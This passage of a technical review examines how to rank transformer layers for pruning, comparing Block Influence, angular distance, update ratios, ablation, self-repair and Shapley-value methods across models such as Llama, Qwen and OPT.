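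$$\mathrm{BI} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^2 \sin^2\varphi$$

so doubling an update roughly quadruples BI, and the tokens that a layer changes most get extra weight. Gromov and colleagues didn't expect the choice between the two to matter much. It probably matters most for layers that do little to most tokens and a lot to a few.

Massive activations distort the measures in different ways. Suppose a text has 128 tokens whose hidden states each have length 50, and a layer adds to each an update of length 10 at right angles to the input. The second column of the table below gives the average of each measure in this case. In the third column, the layer instead adds a massive activation of 3,000 to the first token, also at right angles. In the last column, a later layer removes that activation and updates the other 127 tokens as before.

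| Average over 128 tokens | No massive activation | Layer that adds it | Layer that removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update ratio | 0.200 | 0.667 | 0.206 |
| Relative magnitude | 0.196 | 0.202 | 0.663 |
| BI | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Angular distance | 0.063 | 0.066 | 0.066 |

A single token more than triples the average update ratio of the layer that adds the activation, because that token's input is short compared with its update. It also more than triples the average relative magnitude of the layer that removes the activation, because there the token's output is short compared with its update. BI rises less, by about 40 percent, because it can't exceed 2 for any token, and angular distance barely changes.

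In the layers between these two, averaging the tokens' ratios gives a different result from dividing the average update length by the average input length. If every update has length 10 and the first token's input has length 3,000, the average of the 128 ratios is 0.198. Dividing the averages gives 0.137, because the first token makes up almost a third of the total input length. Averaging the ratios, as Csordás and colleagues do, is safer here. How much the choice matters depends on the model. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) found that the first token's norm peaks at about 310 times the usual size in Llama 3.1 8B but at only 1.5 times in OLMo 2 7B.

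*Rethinking Layer Relevance* averages BI within each text and then across texts, so a short text counts as much as a long one. If a layer's average BI is 0.10 on a text of 10 tokens and 0.02 on one of 1,000 tokens, this method gives 0.06, while pooling all the tokens gives 0.021.

Gromov and colleagues measure only the last token of each text instead of averaging over positions. They do this because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token's hidden state is the only one that can depend on the whole text. This also leaves out the first token and its massive activations. The drawback is that each text supplies one measurement instead of hundreds. They used 10,000 texts.

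*Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) also compares each layer's input and output at the last token, to choose which layers to fine-tune. In three Llama 3 models and Mistral 7B, the layers with the lowest similarity between input and output tended to have the highest empirical Fisher scores, which use squared gradients to estimate how sensitive the loss is to a layer's weights. This supports using similarity to choose which layers to fine-tune, but not which to delete.

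### Sublayers and blocks of layers

All four measures also work for a single sublayer. Csordás and colleagues divide the norm of the attention output by that of the layer's input, $\lVert a_l \rVert / \lVert h_l \rVert$, and the norm of the MLP output by that of the residual stream it is added to, $\lVert m_l \rVert / \lVert h_l + a_l \rVert$. The two ratios don't add up to the ratio for the whole layer. If attention adds $(0, 0, 5, 0)$ to $(3, 4, 0, 0)$ and the MLP then adds $(0, 0, -5, 0)$, the sublayer ratios are 1 and 0.71, but the layer's update is zero. The measurement should therefore match what might be deleted, whether that is a whole layer or only its attention sublayer.

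The same cancellation can occur between layers. Gromov and colleagues remove blocks of $n$ consecutive layers, so they compare the input of layer $l$ with the input of layer $l + n$ and choose the block with the smallest angular distance. If one layer turns the hidden state by 45 degrees and the next turns it back, each has a high score alone, but the distance across the pair is zero. Pruning by single-layer scores would therefore keep both layers, while pruning by two-layer blocks would remove them first. Neither score measures how later tokens might use what the first layer added, which attention in the second layer can copy to them before the MLP removes it.

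### Measured curves, from OPT to Qwen3.5

In *Opportunities for Post-Training Dynamic Layer Sparsity in Large Vision and Language Models*, Dotzel, Jiang and colleagues (2024) measured the update ratio of each sublayer in OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022, to find out whether a model could skip different sublayers for different tokens. The median ratio fell from 20 percent in the 125-million-parameter model to 5.9 percent in the 66-billion-parameter model. Extra layers can't fully explain this drop, because OPT-6.7B had lower ratios than OPT-2.7B, which has the same number of layers but hidden states with fewer dimensions.

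The ratios followed a U-shaped curve across layers, with the highest values in the first and last layers. The paper contradicts itself about the layers in between. In some places it states that earlier layers contribute more than later ones, and in others that deeper layers contribute more, apart from the first few. The data for OPT-13B fit the second description better, since most of the sublayers with ratios below 5 percent were in the earlier part of the model. For that model, deleting the sublayers with the smallest updates first would give a very different order from deleting the deepest layers first. Dotzel and colleagues didn't measure accuracy with the sublayers skipped, so their results don't show which ones the model can do without.

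Gahtan and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare neighboring layers in sixteen models, including the Qwen3.5 and OLMo 2 families. CKA is 1 when the hidden states of a set of texts have the same arrangement in both layers, apart from rotation and overall scale. In the five Qwen3.5 models, which have 24 to 64 layers, it averaged between 0.97 and 0.99. CKA doesn't measure the size of an update, so these figures can't be compared with Dotzel's ratios.

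We should expect the average relative update to be smaller in models with more layers. If every layer added an update of the same length at right angles to all the others, the output after $l$ layers would be $\sqrt{l}$ times as long as one update, ignoring the embedding. The relative magnitude at layer $l$ would then be $1/\sqrt{l}$, which averages 0.47 over 12 layers, 0.31 over 32, 0.28 over 40 and 0.23 over 64. A low average in a deep model therefore does not by itself show that its layers add little that is new. This baseline is only a rough guide, because Gahtan and colleagues found that real updates are correlated.

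Shallow layers rank above deep ones more clearly in newer models than in OPT-13B. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) measured the update ratio and $\cos\varphi$ in Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Phi, Llama and GPT-2 models, both on the last token and averaged over all tokens. In most of them, the updates got relatively smaller in the later layers, which lowers BI through $r^2$. The updates were also nearly at right angles to the residual stream in the middle layers and then pointed increasingly along it, which lowers BI through $\sin^2\varphi$. Csordás and colleagues found a similar drop in the update ratio around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, but the ratio rose again in the last few layers.

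The plots in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* omit the first quarter of the layers and the last layer because their much larger updates would flatten the rest of the curve. A ranking based on these plots would therefore miss the layers with the largest updates.

Angular distance gives similar results. Gromov and colleagues measured it in seven models from the Llama 2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. The smallest distances were mostly across blocks of deep layers, while blocks that included the last layer had some of the largest. In most of these models, then, deleting the layers that change their input least would remove many of the same layers as deleting in reverse order, but would keep the last one. The Qwen models were an exception because a few blocks of shallow layers also changed their input very little.

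## Removing layers to measure the damage

Measures of how much a layer changes its input take little compute and are used to estimate the damage from removing that layer. Testing these estimates requires removing layers and measuring the damage directly. The procedure is simple, but the results are harder to interpret than they appear because removing a layer also changes what the remaining layers do.

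### The procedure and its cost

Researchers first run the intact model on a test and record its score. They then skip one layer, passing its input on unchanged, and rerun the test to see how much worse the score is. They restore that layer and repeat the process for every other layer. The test can be ordinary text, scored by perplexity, or a set of questions, scored by accuracy. Some researchers use the lost accuracy directly as a layer's importance score.

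Averaging the change in loss across several texts is safer than averaging the change in perplexity. Doubling the perplexity adds 0.69 to the loss whether perplexity rises from 5 to 10 or from 20 to 40, but the second rise is four times as large.

Removing each layer in turn from a 32-layer model takes 33 runs of the test, including one with the full model, whereas BI or the update ratio takes a single pass over a calibration text. Ranking attention and MLP sublayers separately takes 65 runs, or 161 for an 80-layer model such as Llama 3 70B. If the test only scores a fixed text, reusing saved layer inputs roughly halves the computation. For example, skipping layer 20 doesn't affect layers 0 to 19, so the run can start by feeding the saved input of layer 20 into layer 21. Over all 32 removals, the model then computes 496 layers instead of 992.

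The test also has to be long enough to distinguish between layers whose removal does little damage. Suppose removing a layer turns 20 right answers wrong and 12 wrong answers right on a 500-question test. Accuracy falls by 1.6 points, but the standard error is about 1.1 points, so the true drop could easily be zero.

### Unfamiliar inputs for the later layers

Skipping a layer removes everything it added to the hidden state, including any increase in length. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PRUNE & COMP*, call the missing growth the magnitude gap. To estimate it for layer $l$, they add up the absolute values of each hidden-state entry over all tokens, before and after the layer, and average the ratio over the $d$ entries:

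$$\alpha_l = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\sum_t |h_{l+1,t,k}|}{\sum_t |h_{l,t,k}|}$$

Here $h_{l,t,k}$ is entry $k$ of token $t$'s hidden state at the input to layer $l$. Averaging over entries limits the effect of massive activations, which occupy only a few entries. Every layer in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B increased the magnitude, and the largest increase, in an early layer, was more than 70 percent.

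Chen and colleagues compensate by multiplying the hidden state by $\alpha_l$ where the layer used to be. In the earlier example, removing a layer that only doubles the hidden state increased the next layer's turn from 27 to 45 degrees. Multiplying the hidden state by 2 brings the turn back to 27. The correction adds no computation when the model runs, because the factor can go into the weights. Multiplying the embeddings and the output matrices of all earlier sublayers by $\alpha_l$ scales the whole stream by that factor, and normalization removes the factor from each sublayer's input.

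In one test, Chen and colleagues removed 7 of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers, chosen by BI. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 6.14 to 57.76, and compensation lowered it to 35.38. This means compensation reversed 0.49 of the 2.24 increase in loss, or about a fifth. The remaining increase presumably comes from lost information and from changes in direction that a single factor can't correct.

The paper's most dramatic result is for a ranking based on gradients, where average perplexity over three texts fell from 513 to 16 with five layers removed. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compensation, because the combined method also ranks the layers again after each removal and may remove different ones. The combined method doesn't always help. When five layers of Qwen3 8B were removed based on their perplexity ranking, it lowered the question-answering score from 92 to 89 percent of the intact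 model's.

The magnitude gap could exaggerate the importance of shallow layers, because the largest increase occurs in an early layer. Measuring this effect would require removing the early layers one at a time and comparing the damage with and without compensation.

A later layer's input can also become unfamiliar in ways other than length. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two sources of damage: deletion, the loss of information about the particular text, and spoofing, the damage done by the replacement value. That value may give later components wrong information or combine with the rest of the hidden state in ways that never occurred in training. Skipping a sublayer replaces its output with zeros, which can cause spoofing as much as any other value.

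To separate spoofing from the loss of information, Li and Janson used gradient descent to find the constant vector that does the least damage when it replaces a component's output. Neither this constant nor zeros contain information about the text, so any extra damage from zeros must come from spoofing. They tested the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people received something. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1 percent as much damage as zeros.

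Replacing outputs with zeros also gave a different ranking of components. A natural benchmark for this task is to replace a component's output with the one it produces when the names in the sentence are changed, which removes little besides the relevant information. The rank correlation with this benchmark was 0.907 for the best constant and 0.590 for zeros. GPT-2 small is small and old, and the sentences are very uniform, so the split between deletion and spoofing could be quite different for whole layers on ordinary text.

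Massive activations show the same effect in a larger model. Setting four of them to zero ruined Llama 2 7B, while setting them to their average values did almost no harm. When compressing a model, it may therefore be better to replace a layer with a constant vector than to delete it. For Llama 2 7B, that would mean storing 4,096 numbers in place of a layer's roughly 200 million weights.

### Self-repair

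Unfamiliar inputs increase the damage from removing a layer. Other parts of the model can reduce this damage by compensating for the missing layer, an effect researchers call self-repair.

The main layer-level evidence comes from McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*. They ran 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, through a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters. They computed each attention sublayer's direct effect, which is how much its output alone adds to the final score of the model's top token. They then replaced that output with the sublayer's output on other prompts. In most layers, the score fell by less than the direct effect, even though later layers had also lost an input they might need.

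Removing an attention sublayer lowered the top token's score by less than the sublayer had contributed, partly because another attention sublayer then contributed more. In one example, removing attention in layer 18 increased the contribution of attention in layer 20. Some late MLPs that normally lower the top token's score also lowered it less after the removal. In the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70 percent of the lost score, so removing a sublayer that had added 2 to the score would lower it by only about 0.6.

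With this method, the direct effects of the early layers were close to zero. Replacing their outputs still did a lot of damage, so they must affect the model's output mainly through later layers.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found compensation strongest in the earlier layers. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, a layer's update tends to reverse part of the previous layer's. The cosine similarity between the two updates averages about −0.2, and the effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. When they removed the previous layer's update, the similarity in some layers became positive, so the next layer added something in the direction of the missing update. They measured the direction of this response but not how much of the lost performance it restored, so it remains unclear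 whether self-repair hides more damage in shallow layers or in deep ones.

The 70 percent figure also doesn't apply to single attention heads. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed heads one at a time in several models, using ordinary training text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied so much between heads and between tokens that they reject any uniform percentage. On some tokens, removing a head improved the prediction.

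Some self-repair comes from the final normalization alone, without help from other components. Removing a head's output often shortens the final hidden state, so the normalization divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes the remaining contributions 2 percent larger. The other 9.5 points become 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as a rough indication.

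Self-repair can also come from the release of opposition. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later MLP responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this explains self-repair in general. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers identified one or two neurons that carried more than half of the signal for judging statements true or false. They then weakened that signal in steps until it reversed.

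The contributions of 68 of the 81 later units that Ahmad and colleagues tested changed roughly in a straight line as the signal weakened. Of these, 52 worked against the signal in proportion to its strength. By contrast, a backup that switches on only when the signal is lost would contribute nothing new at first and then suddenly a lot. The paper covers mainly this one true-or-false task and doesn't rule out true backups elsewhere.

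This distinction affects how to interpret small damage from removing a head. If a later MLP already cancels 0.7 of what the head adds, the head's net effect in the intact model is the remaining 0.3, and removal measures it correctly. If a backup becomes active only after the removal, the head produced the whole effect in the intact model, and removal understates its contribution.

Self-repair helps someone compressing a model in either case, because the compressed model benefits from it too. But if they also remove the layer that compensates, the model loses that benefit.

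### Why damages do not add up

When two layers do the same job, removing either one costs nothing, but removing both can cost a lot. The Shapley value, which averages a layer's gain over every order of switching the layers on, gives such duplicates equal credit. But it doesn't tell us which layers are safe to remove. In each of the three cases below, a model with layers A and B scores 0.6:

| | A and B do the same job | A and B need each other | B undoes what A does |
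|---|---|---|---|
| Score with neither | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Score with only one of them | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Score with both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Damage from removing one | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Damage from removing both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Two layers that duplicate each other have the same Shapley values as two layers that need each other, although you can remove one without damage only in the first case. When one layer undoes what another does, both look worth keeping if you remove them one at a time, even though removing them together would do no damage. The partial reversals that Patrawala and colleagues found between neighboring layers might produce a milder version of this effect.

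A common remedy is to remove one layer, measure the remaining layers again and then choose the next. If layers A and B duplicate each other, B becomes indispensable once A is gone, so this method avoids removing both. It doesn't find pairs that are only safe to remove together. When each layer is chosen by the damage its removal causes, removing 7 of 32 layers takes 203 runs after the first test of the intact model. Testing every set of seven would take about 3.4 million.

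Remeasuring also helped when Chen and colleagues ranked the layers of Llama 3 8B by BI. Removing the seven layers with the lowest initial BI raised average perplexity over three texts from 8.54 to 58.43. Recomputing BI after each removal lowered this to 38.37, about the same improvement as from magnitude compensation alone. Using both lowered it to 27.16.

### Cornerstone layers

Zhang and colleagues estimated Shapley values for the sublayers of Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B on six tests of reading comprehension, science knowledge and common sense. Each MLP in Mixtral is a mixture of experts, a set of eight smaller networks, and the model uses only some of them for each token.

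An exact calculation for 64 sublayers would need $2^{64}$ combinations, or about 18 billion billion. To reduce this number, Zhang and colleagues removed at most four sublayers at a time, because a model missing many sublayers performs no better than chance and adding one back makes no difference. They also sampled only combinations of neighboring sublayers, assuming that distant ones interact weakly. This leaves about 250 combinations, roughly four times as many as removing each sublayer once.

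They expected the limit of four to inflate the Shapley values but not change their order, and they acknowledge that their sampling method may bias the estimates. The order could change if two sublayers that replace each other are too far apart to be removed together. In the example from McGrath and colleagues, attention in layer 20 compensated for attention in layer 18. Removing both as part of a run of neighbors would mean removing five sublayers, one more than the limit. If two duplicates are never removed together, each gets an estimated value of 0 instead of 0.3.

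A few early sublayers had far higher Shapley values than the rest. Zhang and colleagues call them cornerstone layers, and they also removed every sublayer individually to measure the damage:

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sublayers | 64 | 160 | 64 |
| Cornerstones (layers count from 0) | Attention 0, MLP 0, MLP 1 | Attention 0, MLP 0, MLP 3 | Attention 0, MLP 0, MLP 1 |
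| Top three sublayers' share of total Shapley value | 29.1% | 37.0% | 37.5% |
| Average accuracy lost by removing one cornerstone | 29.3 points | 36.7 points | 23.5 points |
| Average accuracy lost by removing one other sublayer | 1.6 points | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |

If all sublayers contributed equally, three of them would account for 4.7 percent of the total in the models with 64 sublayers and 1.9 percent in Llama 3 70B. Removing a single cornerstone usually reduced the Llama models' performance to chance, while Mixtral stayed above chance on five of the six tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that using different experts for different tokens keeps the model from relying too much on any one MLP, but they didn't test this.

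Accuracy is a poor way to compare the cornerstones because it can't fall much below chance. If removing either of two sublayers reduces the model to guessing, the two look equally important, even if removing one raises perplexity far more.

Adding up single-layer damages can overstate the joint damage as well as understate it. Llama 3 8B has 61 sublayers besides the cornerstones, and at 1.6 points each, their losses would total 98 points. The model can't lose that much, because removing a cornerstone lowers its score by about 29 points, which already brings it down to chance level.

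These results support the claim that shallow layers matter more, but they don't show importance declining steadily from input to output. In Llama 3 70B, the MLP in layer 3 is a cornerstone, but the MLPs in layers 1 and 2 are not. The last layer's MLP was among the four highest-valued sublayers on three of the six tests. In Mixtral, the last layer's attention had the largest share of any sublayer on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

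Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cornerstones turn the embeddings into a form that every later layer depends on, while the other layers have overlapping functions. McGrath and colleagues found large damage but small direct effects in early layers, which fits the first part of this explanation. Self-repair in later layers fits the second part. Layers near both ends also get special treatment in later work on compression, where two of the rankings that Chen and colleagues tested always keep the first four layers and the last two because removing them causes severe damage.

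Some of the damage from removing an early layer may come from the magnitude gap, and some from missing massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, the second layer's MLP creates the massive activations. In Llama 3 8B, the second layer's MLP is a cornerstone, and if it creates the massive activations there too, much of the damage from skipping it could come from losing a few nearly constant values. One could test this by skipping the MLP, restoring those values by hand and measuring how much accuracy returns.

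## Which ranking best picks layers to remove

The natural way to compare rankings for compressing a model is to delete the lowest-ranked layers under each one and test the remaining model. Men and colleagues did this and found that BI picks better layers than position does. But Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, found that deleting the last layers works better than BI and five other methods.

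### ShortGPT's comparison

Men and colleagues tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and of Baichuan 2, a family trained mainly on Chinese text. They recorded hidden states on PG19 and ranked the layers in four ways: sequential, reverse-order (the same as ranking by hidden-state norm in these models), relative magnitude and BI. They then deleted more and more layers, without retraining, and measured perplexity and MMLU accuracy.

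The paper's appendix is the better source for reproducing the sequential ranking, because there deletion starts at layer 0, as the name implies. The main text suggests scoring each layer with the negative of its index, so layer 0 would score 0 and layer 31 would score −31. Deleting the lowest scores first would then start at the end of the model, which is the reverse-order ranking.

BI did best, and relative magnitude came close. Reverse order looked good only on MMLU. The paper shows this comparison as curves rather than numbers, so a small gap between BI and relative magnitude is hard to judge.

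As layers were removed, MMLU scores dropped sharply at a certain point rather than declining steadily. Men and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's performance depends on a few critical layers. Alternatively, the model may have already lost so many layers that removing almost any other would have had the same effect.

For a wider set of tests, they deleted about a quarter of the layers by BI. The last column shows how much of the intact model's average score on 11 multiple-choice tests remained:

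| Model | Layers deleted by BI | Layers reverse order would delete | Score kept with BI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21–29 | 23–31 | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 26–35 | 30–39 | 91.6% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 22–30 | 23–31 | 86.6% |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 26–35 | 30–39 | 87.8% |

BI and reverse order mostly choose the same layers to delete. In Llama 2 7B they share seven of nine, and in Baichuan 2 7B they differ only on whether to delete layer 22 or layer 31. At this level of compression, BI's advantage over reverse order comes from keeping the last few layers. BI also selected the same layers in both Llama 2 models when the calibration text was MMLU questions instead of PG19.

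The percentages in the last column somewhat overstate how much ability the pruned models kept, because they include points a model gets by guessing. On CMNLI, for example, the model chooses among three answers, and Llama 2 7B scored 33 percent both before and after the deletion. This counts as keeping 100 percent of its score, although the model could have got that score by guessing. On HellaSwag, which has four options, accuracy fell from 71.3 to 53.0 percent. The pruned model kept 74 percent of its score but only 61 percent of its margin above chance.

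Scores fell far more on tasks that require writing out an answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the score fell from 15.7 to 1.6 percent in Llama 2 7B and from 28.9 to 2.4 percent in Llama 2 13B. Men and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate as the model generates tokens. When they skipped the layers only for the prompt and used every layer for the generated tokens, the scores were 14.7 and 26.9 percent. This variant doesn't make the model smaller. It also doesn't isolate the effect of accumulating errors, because it restores the full computation for each generated token too.

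### Why reverse order did well on MMLU but not on perplexity

A test on the last layer of Llama 2 7B helps explain the split. Men and colleagues deleted the layer and then each of its sublayers separately, and measured perplexity on 100 samples from PG19:

| Deleted | Perplexity | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.60 | – |
| Last layer | 13.37 | 0.56 |
| Its MLP only | 12.35 | 0.49 |
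| Its attention only | 7.65 | 0.01 |

Nearly all the damage from removing the last layer comes from losing its MLP. Men and colleagues suggest that this MLP works with the output matrix to turn the hidden state into token scores, and so belongs to the model's output stage. In an earlier version of the paper, they acknowledge that the last layer's importance contradicts their mathematical argument that deeper layers are more redundant.

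Reverse order deletes the last layer first, so it does this damage immediately, while BI keeps that layer. When Men and colleagues applied BI to a quantized Llama 2 7B, which stores its weights at lower precision, the first five deletions raised perplexity from 8.03 to 11.42. This raised the loss by 0.35, less than the 0.56 from deleting the last layer alone. The comparison is approximate because the two tests used different versions of the model.

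Removing nine layers from the quantized model raised perplexity to 40.78, five times the original value, but barely changed MMLU accuracy, which went from 43.2 to 43.4 percent. A ranking can therefore look good on MMLU even if removing the layers it picks seriously harms next-token prediction.

One reason is that a multiple-choice test only requires the right option to score higher than the others. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and a deletion halves them all, the model still picks the first option, but its loss on that option rises by 0.69. Deleting the last MLP might have a similar effect, though the published test covers only perplexity.

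A reverse-order ranking that always keeps the last layer would have been a stronger baseline for BI. In Baichuan 2 7B, it would remove the same layers as BI, 22 to 30, without measuring hidden states.

### Seven rankings, followed by fine-tuning

Lu and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing which layers to remove in four models: Vicuna 7B (a fine-tuned Llama 2), Qwen1.5 7B, and the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They deleted six layers from Gemma and eight from each of the other models. They then fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and tested them on eight multiple-choice benchmarks.

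Besides reverse order, BI and a random choice, they tried a perplexity ranking, which deletes each layer alone and measures perplexity on WikiText-2. Two other rankings use the size of a layer's weights. The last, called Taylor, estimates how much the loss would change if the weights were zero:

$$I_l = \sum_k \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{l,k}}\, W_{l,k} \right|$$

where $L$ is the loss on a calibration text and $W_{l,k}$ are the weights of layer $l$. This takes a backward pass through the model but no deletions.

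Reverse order had the highest average in every model except Gemma, where Taylor was slightly ahead. Averaged over the four models, it beat the perplexity ranking by 5.3 points. But the results for Llama 3.1 8B look quite different test by test. The numbers below are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Intact model | Reverse order | Perplexity | Taylor | BI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.9 | 63.4 | 33.7 | 28.6 | 24.2 |
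| CMMLU | 55.5 | 54.5 | 27.2 | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| PIQA | 80.0 | 70.0 | 76.3 | 71.4 | 71.8 |
| HellaSwag | 59.1 | 40.1 | 49.3 | 49.6 | 42.0 |
| ARC-easy | 81.8 | 61.7 | 72.9 | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| ARC-challenge | 51.8 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 28.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 33.8 | 29.4 | 26.4 | 27.4 | 20.2 |
| WinoGrande | 74.0 | 62.4 | 57.9 | 71.4 | 53.9 |
| Average of all eight | 63.0 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 48.0 | 40.8 |
| Average without MMLU and CMMLU | 63.4 | 50.6 | 53.5 | 55.0 | 46.2 |

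MMLU and CMMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, account for 72 percent of reverse order's lead over BI. Without them, reverse order falls to third place, behind Taylor and the perplexity ranking. The perplexity ranking leads by 6 to 11 points on PIQA, HellaSwag and ARC-easy, which test the ability to reason about everyday physical situations, pick plausible continuations of a text and answer simple science questions.

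The other models show the same pattern, but more weakly. Across all four models, the perplexity ranking averages 50.9 percent on the six remaining tests and reverse order averages 50.2 percent, so reverse order's overall lead comes entirely from the two exams. This agrees with *ShortGPT*, where reverse order also did better on MMLU than on other measures.

Lu and colleagues' numbers don't support their claim that the result holds when they delete half the layers. At that level, the perplexity ranking averages 36.9 percent over the four models, and reverse order averages 35.4 percent. In Qwen1.5 and Gemma, even the random choice did better than reverse order.

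Random deletion is an easy baseline to beat if it can remove any layer. A random set of 8 of the 32 layers includes layer 0 or layer 1 about 44 percent of the time, and both contain sublayers that Llama 3 8B can't do without. Choosing at random from the other 30 layers would give a more informative baseline.

In the version published at ICLR in 2026, Lu and colleagues add Llama 3 8B and 70B to the comparison and report that their method beats existing ones by 5.6 to 17.3 points on Llama 3.1 8B. Their method includes a different kind of fine-tuning, which fully trains the output matrix and the last three remaining layers. In the 2024 experiments, this fine-tuning raised the reverse-order average on Llama 3.1 8B from 52.7 to 58.1 percent, which is 17.3 points above BI with LoRA. The choice of layers accounts for 11.9 of those points and the fine-tuning for 5.4.

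### Why BI fared so differently in the two studies

The immediate reason is that BI chose layers from opposite ends of the two models. Men and colleagues used it to delete layers 21 to 29 of Llama 2 7B, while Lu and colleagues used it to delete layers 2 to 9 of Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning can't explain this difference, because it took place after the layers were chosen, and it should have raised BI's scores rather than lowered them.

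The calibration text is an obvious suspect. Lu and colleagues computed BI on ten samples from BookCorpus, a collection of books, and cut each one to 128 tokens. That gives at most 1,280 tokens. They also tried other sample sizes:

| Samples | Layers deleted by BI | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 5–8, 11, 12 | 40% |
| 5 | 3–5, 8–10, 13, 19 | 43% |
| 10 | 2–9 | 41% |
| 30 | 2–4, 10–14 | 42% |
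| 50 | 2–7, 10, 13 | 41% |

The sets vary a lot, which suggests that many of these layers have similar BI scores and that small differences between texts determine their order. But using more samples did not shift the choice to the deep layers or improve the result. All the samples were 128 tokens long, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of text length.

Another possible explanation is that Llama 3.1 8B might simply have small directional changes in its shallow layers. This would be surprising, since the relative size of updates falls in the later layers of most models researchers have measured, including other Llama models. The implementation of BI could also contain an error. Computing BI for each layer of this model on both short and long texts would help show which explanation is right.

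Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimDiff*, provide some evidence from the same model with much more calibration text. They used 512 samples of 2,048 tokens from WikiText-2, about 800 times as many tokens as Lu and colleagues, and no fine-tuning. On eight question-answering tests, partly different from Lu's, Llama 3.1 8B had these average scores:

| Layers deleted | BI | SimDiff, squared version |
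|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 4 | 56.5% | 56.6% |
| 6 | 52.8% | 53.0% |
| 8 | 36.8% | 49.0% |
| 10 | 39.2% | 43.4% |
| 12 | 38.7% | 38.8% |

BI did as well as the new method up to six deleted layers, then lost 16 points when two more were deleted. So BI can fail on Llama 3.1 8B at eight deletions even with a long calibration text, while Llama 2 7B withstood nine. This suggests that the choice of model is part of the explanation. The result doesn't confirm that BI favors the shallow layers in Llama 3.1 8B, because *SimDiff* doesn't list the layers it deleted from that model.

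BI also failed in other models. With 12 layers deleted, perplexity on WikiText-2 reached 1,833 in Mistral 7B and 10,916 in Qwen2.5 0.5B, which has only 24 layers, compared with 34.7 in Llama 2 13B. Men and colleagues also found large differences between two non-transformer models. With a quarter of the layers deleted using BI, Mamba 2.8B kept 90 percent of its average score and RWKV 7B kept 71 percent.

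*SimDiff* attributes the collapses to cosine similarity's blindness to the size of an update, and possibly to noise in the directions. The method combines BI with a second measure, $D$:

$$I = \alpha\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-D}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\frac{\mathrm{BI}}{2}$$

In the squared version, $D$ is the average squared length of the update. In the absolute version, $D$ is the average absolute change per entry, which gives less weight to extreme values. The squared version distinguishes between layers only when their updates are short, because the first fraction is already 0.99995 when $D$ is 10.

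The results don't isolate the benefit of measuring size. To set $\alpha$, Chen, Zhang and colleagues delete layers using two candidate values, measure each pruned model's perplexity on 100 samples from WikiText-2, drop the worse end of the range and repeat. They can therefore test several sets of layers and keep the best, but they test only one set chosen by BI. A fairer comparison would also select from several BI sets, for instance by computing BI on different texts.

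The new measure isn't reliable in every case either. Mistral 7B had a perplexity of 1,131 after the squared version was used to choose 12 layers to delete, against 48 with the absolute version. On Llama 2 7B, the squared version's average score was 1.5 points above BI's, but only because of one test, WSC, where it scored 60.6 percent, BI scored 36.5 and the intact model scored 37.5. BI was 1.1 points ahead on average across the other nine tests. Some of the paper's figures for Qwen2.5 3B are identical to those for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so they are best ignored.

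### What a good set says about a single layer

It's tempting to conclude from a successful deletion that each deleted layer was unimportant. Lu and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B contain a good counterexample. With ten calibration samples, the Taylor ranking deleted layers 22 to 29. With 30 samples, it deleted layer 20 instead of layer 29. The scores, all after LoRA fine-tuning, were:

| Layers deleted | Chosen by | MMLU | Average of eight tests |
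|---|---|---|---|
| 22–29 | Taylor, 10 samples | 28.6% | 48.0% |
| 20, 22–28 | Taylor, 30 samples | 66.1% | 55.5% |
| 24–31 | Reverse order | 63.4% | 52.7% |

(The paper's test of sample sizes gives an average of 36 percent for the first set, but that row repeats the results for deleting half the layers. The figures above come from the main experiment.)

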